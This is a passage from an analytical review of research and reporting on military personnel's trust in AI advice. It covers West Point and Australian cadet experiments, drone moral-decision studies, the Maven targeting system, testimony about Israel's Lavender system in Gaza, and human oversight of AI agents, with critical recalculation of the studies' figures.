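Even these figures include trials in which the participant had already picked the wrong answer and the algorithm agreed, so there was no right answer to give up. During practice, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 11 per cent of the time when the algorithm contradicted it (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and civilians about 35 per cent (18.2 ÷ 0.52). Counting this way makes the cadets' advantage look larger.

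A more serious problem is that the figures for rejecting correct advice include too many rounds. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets completed 236 × 5 = 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions used an algorithm, so about 524 rounds should have included its advice. The advice was randomly right or wrong, so it would have contradicted the first answer in only about half of those, or some 260. The table has 516, which must be nearly all the rounds with advice from an algorithm.

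The 229 "rejections" must therefore include many cases in which a cadet gave the right answer, the algorithm agreed and the cadet sensibly kept it. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials. If cadets began with a wrong answer in 23 per cent of those, as they did in practice, they had only about 59 opportunities to reject correct advice. Their true rate of algorithm aversion could then be at most 11 per cent of all 516 trials, rather than 44 per cent. The same calculation gives a maximum of 24 per cent for the civilians.

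This also explains why the two groups look so alike. Right advice appeared in about half of the trials, and both groups usually kept their first answers, so both rates were bound to fall a little below 50 per cent. The comparison can't show whether cadets were more or less averse to algorithms than civilians. It also can't support the conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, because it counts agreement with the algorithm as aversion to it.

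Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from participants' confidence in their own first answers. They could resolve this by publishing how often participants who were wrong at first kept their answer after receiving correct advice.

### Algorithms, analysts and the promise of testing

The cadets treated algorithms and human analysts almost identically. They changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time after an algorithm's advice and 6.1 per cent after an analyst's. The civilians did so 12.1 and 11.1 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. (The summary tables give higher overall rates, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. On either set of figures, cadets changed their answers about 60 per cent as often as civilians.)

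The cadets may therefore have been less willing to take advice from anyone, rather than especially alert to the faults of AI. Training on how algorithms fail would do little for people whose real weakness is abandoning their own judgment whenever somebody disagrees.

The cadets were influenced more than the civilians by how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The civilians' figures were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. However, Horowitz and Kahn found that the full group of 9,000 adults did rely more on advisers described as well tested. They also found that the public changed their answers most often for a well-tested human, but preferred the algorithm when both advisers were still in training.

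Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of "justified confidence", their term for calibrated trust. The response was reasonable given what the cadets had read, because real systems that pass extensive tests should make fewer errors. But in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, and would presumably respond the same way if a manufacturer made that claim in its advertising. To find out whether their confidence is justified, researchers would have to make the well-tested adviser more accurate in some sessions but not in others, and see whether cadets notice.

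### Enthusiasm without much faith in accuracy

After the task, participants said how far they agreed with seven statements about AI. The table shows net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) for five of them.

| Statement | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| AI has many beneficial applications | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
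| AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers, and they did not think it was more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues combined all seven answers into an index of trust from 0 to 1, on which the cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians (0.61 versus 0.59), even though they relied on AI much less.

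The index partly explains this because it counts excitement about AI as trust, and someone can be excited about a technology without expecting it to identify an aircraft correctly. Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans is closer to how this literature usually defines trust, and on that measure the cadets were clearly more sceptical. In the statistical model, the index did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so such a questionnaire would tell a commander very little about which soldiers are likely to over-rely on AI.

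### Did training make the difference?

The press reported the experiment as a success for training, as in Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The article also describes the adviser as a chatbot and says cadets looked at the tool's "own confidence indicators", though they had actually read a sentence about testing.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training makes appropriate use of AI more likely, but say they "cannot definitively prove" it. Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training could work, and that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

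Every cadet had received some training, so the experiment did not vary it. Crediting training for the results would require ruling out the many other differences between the cadets and the civilians. West Point selects its students, who may have been more careful than average before they arrived. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent of the cadets had an education in science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. The cadets also all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.

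The difference in skill is perhaps the most important. The civilians scored 52 per cent on a two-way choice, barely better than guessing, which suggests that many of them had not understood the task or were not trying very hard. A cadet who has checked the wing tips has good reason to keep his answer, but someone who is guessing has little, and changing an answer on the advice of a supposedly well-tested algorithm is then not obviously a bias.

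Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and background in AI, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained. The earlier survey also suggests that skill explains only part of the gap. When an algorithm advised them, adults who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with just over 25 per cent for those who got every round wrong. The cadets' practice scores were higher than the civilians' by a quarter of the scale, which on this evidence would lower the rate at which they changed their answers by only about two percentage points.

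But five practice rounds measure skill badly. A person who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right, so the high scorers include some lucky guessers, which makes skill look less important than it is. The model's adjustment is also weak because skilled participants are less inclined to abandon a right answer but have more right answers to abandon. These two effects could cancel out in a model that includes every trial with wrong advice.

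In the model, cadets' AI background, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, had no significant relationship with following wrong advice. This result doesn't support the claim that teaching cadets about AI protects them from these errors.

Kahn and colleagues rely here on the earlier survey, which suggested that people with a little background in AI over-rely on it, while those with none and those with a great deal do not. They argue that the cadets, with an average score of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, were further along this curve than the civilians, who averaged 0.25. Whether that should help depends on where the curve peaks. In the survey's raw averages, reliance on the algorithm was highest at a score of about 0.2. But Horowitz and Kahn also fitted a curve that took account of other differences between people, in which reliance depends on 1.289 times the score minus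 1.547 times its square. That curve peaks at:

1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42

This is almost exactly the cadets' average, though the match is approximate because the two papers weight the parts of the score slightly differently. On the fitted curve, the average cadet should have been near the point of greatest reliance on AI, so something other than general background in AI probably kept the cadets from following bad advice.

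The three years between the surveys also make the comparison harder. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the civilians, who were surveyed first, had probably never seen a chatbot produce false information, while nearly all the cadets must have. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. But how readily people believe an algorithm does depend on what they know about technology, even if the identification task itself does not. Kahn and colleagues also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from being surveyed later.

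West Point could run a better test at little expense by giving cadets the task in their first week and again after they have studied AI, or by teaching half of a year group about AI a term before the other half. Testing American civilian students in the same month would remove the differences in date and nationality. Until somebody does this, we can say that these cadets resisted bad advice well, but we can't attribute that to West Point's teaching.

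### Labels on a gunner's screen

Australian trainee officers took a similar test with a simulated weapon. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), an Australian Army occasional paper, describes the study. The researchers wanted to know whether labels from "vision AI", software that detects, tracks and labels objects on a screen, would improve or worsen decisions about whether to shoot.

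The participants were 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy, four of whom reported combat experience. Each acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission from 500 metres away. They watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each and could fire by aiming a crosshair with a mouse and clicking. Their orders allowed them to open fire only after "positive identification of hostile intent".

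In half the clips, a person in military or civilian clothing came out of a cabin and produced a rifle or a camera. In the other half, a man or a woman walked past and produced a gun or a phone. Some clips had a text label, like those of real vision AI, that described what was on the screen correctly or incorrectly. The others had no label. The researchers counted it as correct to shoot anyone with a weapon and to spare everyone else.

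In the first round, the labels made no significant difference. The 54 trainees made the right decision 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with incorrect ones. The researchers suspected that the trainees had seen the clips too clearly to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for a second round with 27 new trainees. Overall accuracy fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. The trainees did slightly better with incorrect labels (72.2 per cent) than with correct ones (69.4 per cent), presumably by chance.

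Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that some of the ethical worry about vision AI is premature and some of the optimism unfounded, but their sample is too small to support either conclusion. When the blurred clips showed a person in military clothing holding a rifle, the estimated chance of a right decision was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label. Even this difference of almost 18 points was not statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed an effect large enough to matter a great deal on a battlefield.

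The trainees also had good reasons to ignore the labels. The instructions warned them that labels could be wrong, and half were. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The researchers treat this as evidence that trust is fragile, but losing trust was also the correct response to labels this bad. They propose that future studies use labels that are right 80 per cent of the time, which would show whether trainees also abandon a system that deserves some trust.

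The trainees' accounts of the labels do not quite match their decisions. In the blurred round, trainees said the label had helped in 37.7 per cent of answers about correct labels, and said it had done harm in 45.2 per cent of answers about incorrect ones. These shares were lower when the picture was clear. People may not know what influenced them, or the labels may have swayed some decisions in ways that averaged out.

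The camera had a much larger effect than any label. It had an unusual shape, and the trainees often seem to have mistaken it for a weapon. The researchers estimate that trainees shot a person in military clothing holding the camera 68 per cent of the time in the clear clips and 80 per cent in the blurred ones. A correct label should have been most useful here, but the published analysis does not report the effect of labels separately for cameras and rifles.

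Oddly, the researchers conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They write that trainees were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held their fire and 68.9 per cent of the time when they should have fired. The first figure cannot be correct if they usually shot the person with the camera. It makes sense if 96.1 per cent of decisions to hold fire were right and 68.9 per cent of decisions to shoot were right. If *x* is the share of clips in which trainees fired, the overall accuracy of 77.6 per cent then gives:

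0.689*x* + 0.961(1 − *x*) = 0.776, so *x* ≈ 0.68

The trainees were too quick to shoot, firing in about two-thirds of the clips although only half of the people were armed. For anyone designing such software, stopping gunners from killing unarmed people is therefore more urgent than helping them overcome a reluctance to fire.

### Advice on moral choices

Identifying an aircraft or a rifle has a correct answer, but many military decisions, such as whether killing a group of fighters justifies the risk to nearby civilians, have none that an operator can check on the screen. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave cadets decisions of this kind in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*.

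The cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. Some of the decisions were morally difficult. Each cadet worked without AI in one block of trials, with an "aggressive" AI in another and with a "conservative" AI in a third. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the difficult cases. They also said they felt less responsible when working with either AI.

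The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of causing an outcome. An indirect measure, which did not rely on asking the cadets, showed a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases. Their sense of causing the outcome therefore did not simply fall along with the responsibility they reported, since a cadet can feel that she launched the strike and still feel that the decision was partly someone else's.

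The same team measured the fall in responsibility in a separate experiment, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels did a similar drone task with and without AI recommendations, and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. After seeing the result of each decision, they rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible).

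Participants' average rating of their own responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was also lower under time pressure, at 70.8 when they had 4 seconds and 73.3 when they had 15. The effect of AI is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about six points or 3 per cent of the scale. Participants who had an AI's advice still felt largely responsible for what they did.

The lower ratings under time pressure do not establish that people in a hurry rely more on the AI, as Salatino and colleagues expected and take them to support, because people can feel less responsible for a rushed decision whether or not a machine advised them. Only the kind of case had a significant reported effect on how often participants attacked: 96 per cent when an attack was clearly justified, 60 per cent in the morally difficult cases and 2 per cent when an attack was clearly wrong. The AI may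 still have influenced decisions, because if it recommended attacking in some cases and holding fire in others, its effects could cancel out in the average. The earlier experiment avoided this problem by testing an aggressive AI and a conservative one separately.

Even a small drop in how responsible people feel is a concern, because one reason for keeping a human in the loop is that somebody should answer for the decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a "moral buffer", in which operators defer to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt. However, neither drone experiment tested whether people who felt less responsible took less care. Some may simply have meant that they had shared the decision with an adviser, and they might have said the same if the adviser had been human.

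Unlike the drone experiments, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) included a human adviser for comparison. In the study, 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a talking humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose whose lives to sacrifice. They could save all the civilians and lose all the soldiers, with 6 million deaths, or save all the soldiers and lose all the civilians, with 4 million deaths. They could also choose one of three compromises between these extremes.

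After the cadets made a first choice, the assistant advised each of them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 changed their choice, including 49 per cent of those advised by the robot and 48 per cent of those advised by the human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with the choice they had first made.

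The near-identical figures for the robot and the human resemble the West Point result, although a difference of about 25 percentage points could go undetected in groups this small. The study also had no group that received no advice, so some cadets may have changed their choice because the researchers asked again, which can suggest that the first answer was wrong. Still, a cadet who moves towards sacrificing civilians and then moves back within minutes probably did not hold a firm view.

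Tossell and colleagues found that advice swayed about half of their cadets, while the West Point cadets rarely changed their answers and the Australians' decisions hardly varied with the labels. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that cadets cannot check a moral trade-off as they can a wing tip. The nine-country survey fits this explanation, since people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where part of the aircraft was hidden.

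If so, the West Point figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from the conditions in which advice is least persuasive, because they cover only rounds in which participants could see the answer for themselves. Kahn and colleagues had a sound reason to leave out the harder rounds, since it would be unfair to call participants biased for following advice they could not check. But officers who receive a list of targets from software such as Maven often cannot check it either. The cadets' answers from the harder rounds already exist, and would show whether they remained cautious when they could not see the answer themselves.

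## What users of AI targeting software say

Nobody died when the West Point cadets followed bad advice, but people who use targeting software in operations can kill someone by mistake, and superiors have demanded more targets from some of them. In one set of interviews, American soldiers who helped develop the Maven Smart System described learning when to switch its algorithms off. In another, Israeli intelligence officers said they cleared people for bombing after checking little more than whether the target was a man.

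### Maven and the soldiers who helped to develop it

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven. Between June 2023 and February 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and her team interviewed current and former members of the corps, staff of the Pentagon's intelligence office, and contractors. They also watched an exercise. Probasco attributes no quotations to individuals and does not say in her account of the methods how many people the team interviewed.

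The corps improved Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. The table shows how software and people divided the work.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Gathers data from satellites and other sensors and highlights images that may show a target | Select the algorithms and review the highlighted images |
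| Choosing targets | Maps friendly forces and targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command | Choose or dismiss targets and approve strikes |
| Firing | Passes the approved target to a firing unit | Fire the weapon |
| Assessing damage | Stores the assessments | Examine the damage |

A human is therefore in the loop for each strike, but an analyst who reviews only highlighted images will not notice a rocket launcher that the algorithm missed.

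The main gain was in staffing, as the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of an American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Maven cut the time needed for targeting by a factor of 100, but that figure appears to be the reduction in staff.

Army leaders hope that units with Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. If 20 people divided the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which may be enough to dismiss a burnt-out truck but not to establish who is inside a house. Probasco does not report that any user has worked at that speed.

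### How the corps came to trust it

Some soldiers were sceptical at first about using AI to direct artillery, and one told Probasco's team that it did not work. They changed their minds with experience, but operators still disabled an algorithm when they noticed that it had become less accurate. In one case, soldiers saw that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it.

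The soldiers relied on the software less when it became less reliable, which is better evidence of calibrated trust than a high score on a questionnaire. Several things made this possible. The developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so soldiers could report a fault and see a new version within months. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them the system and asked what frustrated them. The programme also dropped some suppliers and sometimes gave two suppliers the same task, so it could replace a poor algorithm.

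However, Probasco chose this case because she considered it a success and wanted to know how others could repeat it. Many of her interviewees had built, managed or sold the system, and she may not have interviewed soldiers who still thought it useless. She does not report how often operators disabled an algorithm, or how often they failed to notice that one had got worse. Such a decline is also easier to notice in an exercise, where somebody knows where the practice targets are, than in a war, where a wrong label may never be discovered.

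New users of Maven may not trust it as much as the corps does. In 2024 the software's long-term future was unclear, but by April 2026 the Pentagon was turning it into a formal programme for use across its commands, according to CSET's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Most new users will not have helped to develop it, so they will be more like the F-16 squadron pilots, many of whom had doubts at first, than the test pilots.

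### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza and been directly involved with AI that generated targets. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) describes two systems. The Gospel marks buildings that militants are said to use, and Lavender marks people.

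According to the officers, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned features these people shared, such as patterns of communication, and searched for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People above a chosen score became potential targets, and at its peak the system marked about 37,000 people.

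The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were not militants. Ninety per cent was also the minimum accuracy that the American soldiers in the Picatinny survey wanted from AI that distinguishes friend from foe.

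The 90 per cent accuracy rate probably did not hold. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that staff lowered the score needed for an attack on days without enough targets. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people score above the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are misidentified. Lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people who resemble known militants less closely, and 30 per cent of these are misidentified. The error rate for the whole list is then about 17 per cent (2,500 of 15,000 people), but the officers using it may still believe that it is 90 per cent accurate.

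B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect and handled dozens a day. He checked that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Strikes were also subject to an assessment of expected civilian harm, but officers said that for junior suspects this assessment used a fixed limit, which two of them put at 15 and 20 civilian deaths.

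Some officers did not regard their reliance on Lavender as a failure. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. Another officer argued that in war it was not worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant, and accepted that some attacks would therefore be mistakes. Neither reason required believing that the software was right about any particular person.

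The officers' accounts also differ, so it is unclear how long the mass bombing of junior militants lasted. One officer, called E., said it lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs. If so, it was ending at about the time other officers said the army approved Lavender's lists. Another officer said the list of people whose homes the army tracked grew to tens of thousands several weeks into the war. The officers may have worked in different units or misremembered dates.

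### The military's reply and the Washington Post's reporting

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account, telling the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was a terrorist. It described the software as "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said the database was not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assessed the expected civilian harm for each strike.

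In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which the NZ Herald reprinted. The investigation drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, including soldiers and former senior commanders. The table compares the three accounts.

| Question | The six officers | The Post's interviewees | The Israeli military |
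|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | Scores people on how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references intelligence and predicts nothing about individuals |
| What did analysts have to check? | For junior suspects, only that the target was a man | One piece of human intelligence, down from two before the war; at times only that the target was male | Whether each target meets legal definitions and the military's own rules |
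| How long did checking take? | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect, according to one officer | From three minutes to five hours | No time given |

The Post's interviewees confirmed the scores and the weaker checks. One intelligence officer said some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person thought it acceptable to halve the checking in wartime, but added they "sometimes cut all the work".

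The military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant is hard to reconcile with an earlier lecture, given in 2023 by one of its officers. The officer, who headed an AI centre in its signals-intelligence unit, described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, according to footage that Abraham obtained. He also said that people still made the final decisions. In November 2023 the military had acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

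The dispute over checking is harder to settle. The officers said they had permission to skip checks that the military says its directives require, so the two accounts contradict each other. If the officers had said only that they skipped the checks, the accounts could both be accurate, since units might have ignored the rules. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, outsiders cannot fully judge such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

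In a footnote citing the Post's investigation, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence commanders had accepted. The investigation gives limited support to this claim. Three minutes is nine times as long as 20 seconds, but the range seems to cover buildings as well as people, and probably senior commanders as well as junior suspects. Checking only that someone is male need not take three minutes. The two explanations are also compatible, since officers may spend only seconds on each name because their commanders have accepted a certain level of confidence.

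### Approving a strike without judging it

On B.'s account, a human was in the loop for every strike. Whether this protected anyone depends on which mistakes the human could catch.

Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and 10 of those 100 are women (an invented figure). Checking that each target is male removes the 10 women. That leaves 90 mistakes among 990 targets, so the error rate falls only from 10 to 9.1 per cent. According to B., the most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man. These men would all pass the check. An officer who tried to find out who now had the phone would have been much more likely to catch the mistake, but this would have taken longer.

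More time would not have been enough without better information. One soldier told Dwoskin about software that estimated how many people remained in an area before his unit bombed about 50 buildings. The software used mobile phones to estimate how many people were present, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a building got a green light and the case could go to a commander. For example, if the software detected 2,000 people in a district of 10,000 residents, it would calculate an occupancy of 20 per cent and show green. If another 1,500 people were there, mostly children without phones, the true figure would be 35 per cent, but a commander could not learn this from the green light alone, even with another hour to consider it.

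Analysts could look up the information behind a prediction, but reports to senior commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from those of human sources. An internal audit had found that an algorithm was weak at understanding Arabic slang. A commander who knew this still could not tell which reports to doubt.

People still exercised judgment in this process, but much of it came earlier, when they chose the score that made someone a target, decided who counted as a Hamas operative and set the permitted number of civilian deaths. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home. He did it on his own initiative because attacks had slowed, and later thought it had been a serious decision. That decision probably mattered much more than any single approval, but a rule requiring a human to approve each strike would not have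 covered it.

Automation bias is a poor description of what the Israeli officers did. People in the experiments were free to reject a machine's advice, whereas the officers said their superiors had asked them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order. Training people to doubt algorithms would help little if their commanders have told them not to check the output.

Sebastian Ben Daniel, a critic of Israel's conduct of the war, argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that a human's approval of each strike reveals very little when software produces targets by the thousand. He argues that the law applies to each attack separately, so each can look defensible even though together they kill an enormous number of people. The arithmetic supports him, since 1,000 strikes that are each allowed to kill up to 20 civilians could kill 20,000 without any officer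 exceeding the limit. This would be true even if every officer checked carefully, so his argument is partly an objection to the limit itself.

The pace of bombing is weaker evidence of hasty checks than the testimony is. Ben Daniel reports that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. According to Dwoskin, about 300 soldiers staffed the centre that produced targets. If each worked 12 hours a day, that came to more than eight hours of work for each target attacked. Not all of them were analysts, and they also had to examine targets that nobody attacked. Still, the total alone doesn't show that anyone approved a strike in seconds, so that claim depends on the testimony.

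### How far to believe the witnesses

The Israeli witnesses had a good reason to stay anonymous because, according to Dwoskin, describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel. But their anonymity prevents readers from checking their military roles or motives. People troubled by what they did may also be more willing than others to talk to a journalist.

If the six anonymous officers are truthful, their accounts show that a practice existed in their units, but not how common it was. B.'s account is more credible because it damages him, and because he defended the software while admitting how little he had checked. The Post's reporting adds support, but the newspaper may have interviewed some of the same people, so the two investigations may not be fully independent.

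The same caution applies to *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage. It premiered in Venice in September 2026 and draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel as well as earlier reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026). In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) present the film as the testimony of those responsible for killing civilians. It has considerably more witnesses than the six in the original article, but Abraham also wrote that article, so the groups may overlap. Israel condemned the film when almost no one had seen it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage*, so its reaction is poor evidence of whether the testimony is accurate.

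Interviewees whose organisation has welcomed the researcher are less likely to volunteer a system's worst failures. Members of the 18th Airborne Corps, which let Probasco's team watch an exercise, had reason to be proud of Maven because they had helped to create it. They are good witnesses to how it works and why they came to use it. Because they had reason to favour the system, their admission that they sometimes disabled algorithms is more persuasive than their praise.

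The Americans were mostly describing exercises, in which a commander could wait for a better algorithm. The Israelis were describing the weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023, when, according to B., superiors shouted at his unit to produce more targets. American soldiers might also stop checking under similar pressure, so the contrast between the accounts does not show that they are more careful.

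### The war with Iran and the arrival of AI agents

US forces used Maven under that kind of pressure in the war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it brought information to senior American commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. Such reports describe the system's speed but not what its users thought of its advice. Faster information could improve judgment, because a commander who gets a report in ten minutes instead of five hours has more time to question it before a strike planned for that evening. The commander has less time if the strike goes ahead as soon as the report arrives.

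Critics fear the second outcome. At a hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Israeli testimony makes this concern reasonable, but it can't show what happened in American command posts. It would help to know how often commanders there rejected targets that Maven helped to find, and why.

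Ukrainian forces also use decision-support software in combat. Kahn and colleagues name three systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and provide recommendations. Only the operators could explain when they ignore those recommendations. Ukrainian forces also fly drones that guide themselves in the last phase of flight. A pilot who picks a tank and then loses the radio link may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside it. Only pilots could explain how they feel about that and whether it changes which targets they pick, because accuracy figures don't measure either.

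American forces are starting to use AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with them. At an Air Force conference the same month, Michael Hiatt, the technology chief of the weapons company Epirus, said that trust in a system was crucial when operators had only seconds to respond to a threat. He was discussing defence against drones, and *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he wanted humans to be in the loop at first, but eventually to start the process and then stay out of the loop. Hiatt described what an operator would think when pressing the button, but he was speaking for a company that sells such weapons, and an operator might be less eager to leave the loop.

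Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of US Army Cyber Command, described a more cautious approach in October 2026, saying that all work by the command's agents currently had a human in the loop. Staff watch agents perform routine tasks, and a board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Eubank can speak with authority about the command's policy, but not about how closely tired analysts check the agents' work. The agents also report to the human team daily. If they act between reports without waiting for approval, the human is on the loop for those actions.

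Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took a support officer six months. Six months is about 125 working days. If checking the work properly took a tenth as long as doing it, an officer would need more than 12 working days to review what the agent produced in two. To keep up, the command would have to assign at least six officers to each agent, check only a sample of its work, or let people approve work they had not read.
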